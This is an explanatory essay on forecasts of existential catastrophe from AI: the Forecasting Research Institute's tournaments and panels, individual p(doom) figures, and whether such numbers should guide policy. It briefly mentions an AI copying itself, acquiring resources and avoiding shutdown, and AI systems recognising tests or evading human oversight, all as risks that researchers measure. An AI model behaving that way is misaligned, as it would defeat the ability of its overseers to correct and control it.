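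Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. In most forecasting tournaments, discussion brings people closer because they usually adjust when they learn a fact they had missed. In this tournament, each side heard the other's arguments and mostly found them unconvincing.

Both groups had weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled quickly, and many of them knew little about AI. Experts on existential risk often chose their work because they already thought the danger was high. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed to the end may not have been typical of experts.

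### What kept them apart

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and asked them to find the source of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts.

By the end, the median concerned participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. But both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks by 2100. Their estimates for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing extinction or some other severe decline in that time, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned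 group gave it 40%.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed and where the burden of proof lies. The sceptics expected a slow process in which people would notice problems and respond, and they wanted strong evidence before believing in something that had never happened. The concerned participants thought that an entity more intelligent than humans was too unlike earlier technologies for past experience to be reassuring.

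The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. The best candidate was a finding by an independent tester such as METR that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would have closed little of the gap, because the sceptics would have raised their estimates only slightly. It is therefore doubtful that the events of 2026, which alarmed many people, would have reconciled the two groups.

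### Who has been more accurate so far

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

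The experts, who gave the higher estimate of the risk, were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. But the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimate of the danger. Even a clear link would have been weak evidence for the higher estimate, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon solve hard mathematical problems and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

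The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Longer timelines evidently don't explain why some superforecasters are calmer about the risk.

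Later in the spring of 2026, the institute asked the panel about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the questions, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians. The 2022 tournament included a similar question.

| Median chance that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
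|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022 the experts' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', but by 2026 it was only about twice as high. The gap may have narrowed because views changed or because different people answered. The 2026 panel includes economists and people from industry, whereas many of the 2022 experts specialised in the dangers of AI. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, though only to one in a thousand. That rise fits the evidence that they had underestimated how fast AI was improving.

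Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when the institute told them to assume rapid progress, according to Insider.gr. Optimists and pessimists also agreed that the risk would be much lower if AI improved more slowly and society had time to adapt. One participant thought deaths on such a scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. That view is closer to Gates's warning than to Hubinger's.

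Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on when. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields surveyed people who planned to attend. The 59 who allowed their answers to be published gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At about the time of the 2022 tournament, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 4%. Neither figure represents what experts in general believe. People who think the danger is small rarely work on preventing it, and Metaculus users who underestimate the risk of extinction can't lose their reputation if it happens.

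Asking people to predict other people's opinions can also cause confusion. In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of forecasters to predict how the panel would later judge the state of AI, but it reported the answers as the probability of the outcome itself. The institute corrected the report after readers found the error, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

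### Figures from individuals

Newspapers mostly quote the p(doom) of well-known people, and often drop the outcome or the period.

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | March 2023 | No number, but "the obvious thing that would happen" | Everyone dies | After someone builds superhuman AI under conditions like today's |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
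| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction | 10 years |

Yudkowsky's statement is conditional, so it doesn't give his overall probability that everyone will die. If he thought governments had a 50% chance of preventing such a machine, that overall probability would be about half the one he gives for everyone dying once it exists. Amodei's 25% includes outcomes far milder than extinction, so it doesn't show that he is more pessimistic than Hubinger, who works for him.

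LeCun's estimate is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. Two researchers interviewed for a video series in 2026 gave estimates in between. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to appear were mainly those with something to say.

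Small changes in wording considerably alter the meaning of these figures. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", but the summary above the article has "this decade". Hubinger's wording allows until 2036, and the summary cuts that time by more than half while keeping the same probability, which makes the forecast much more frightening.

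Many of the figures are close to 10%, but three of them are not independent, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would. When Musk gave his figure, he said that he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was of a risk above 50%, and that he gave a lower figure because other people thought the risk was lower. In 2026, Hinton was commenting on Hubinger's number.

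*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem. It reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The answers centred on about 10%, the same as the median of the December 2024 survey. The researchers warn that the models did not reach this figure independently. The models' answers probably reflect their training data, which include published surveys of experts, and choices their developers made. Citing the result as support for the experts would therefore count the experts twice. People read the same surveys and headlines, so some may also say 10% because it has become the usual answer.

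Hinton admitted that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, so he was probably claiming only that the risk is too large to ignore and that disaster is not the most likely outcome. A figure of 3% or 30% would have expressed this modest claim nearly as well.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, even though it has never happened, because they can calculate orbits from well-tested physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates depend on personal judgement. In their view, nobody has shown that anyone's judgement is good enough for this purpose.

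A superforecaster's record doesn't solve the problem, because very small probabilities are hard to check even for ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 different events a 1% chance each. About three should happen if that is right, but probably none if the true chance is 0.1%. It would take hundreds of such forecasts to tell the two apart, and they would all concern things like elections and wars rather than extinction. This tenfold difference is about as large as the one between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the tournament.

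The outcome would not settle who was right either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction can occur even if someone reasonably called it improbable, and that people can survive against the odds. It also argues that an extinction probability is uninformative unless its time period and assumptions are stated, and most figures in headlines don't meet that standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. They consider one group's forecast a poor justification when another group's figure is eight times lower. They prefer policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as better computer security or rules requiring AI companies to disclose accidents.

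One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A minister who allows a company to build a more powerful system has judged the danger acceptable, even if she never writes down a number. Policies that are worth having at almost any level of risk, such as better security, only postpone the difficulty. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be sensible if the risk were 20% but hard to defend if it were one in a million.

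Scott Alexander had made another reply a few months before their essay appeared. He argued that a probability expresses how likely the speaker thinks something is, and that people shouldn't expect it to show how much the speaker knows as well. Someone can reasonably give a 50% chance to a coin landing heads and to the answer being "yes" to a question in a language they can't read, even though their evidence in the two cases is very different. The alternative is to use words such as "unlikely" or "concerned", which made the polls of the public so hard to compare.

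Alexander is right that a vague word is no more reliable than a rough number. But readers tend to assume a number is precise, and Scripps News remarked that the figures in the September warnings "sounded precise". Speakers could prevent some of the misunderstanding by giving a range, as Carlsmith did, and saying how much a good argument would change it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to low estimates. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify LeCun's estimate of zero either, and a government that shouldn't rely on the first shouldn't use the second to reassure people. Their argument is a reason to be uncertain about the size of the risk, not to be confident that it is small.

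Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the 0.38% estimate from the tournament's superforecasters comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the British limit for the risk that an industry may impose on a member of the public. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times that limit. A regulator who applied the limit mechanically would approve or refuse the technology depending on which group's estimate they used. Even the superforecasters' estimate would be too high under the stricter standards for accidents that kill many people at once.

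The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments with Yoshua Bengio as chair, doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and concentrates on what researchers can observe, such as whether AI systems can work unsupervised for long periods, recognise when they are being tested or evade human oversight. Omitting a probability avoids the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor complain of. It also leaves ministers to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, and the report warns that they may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence.
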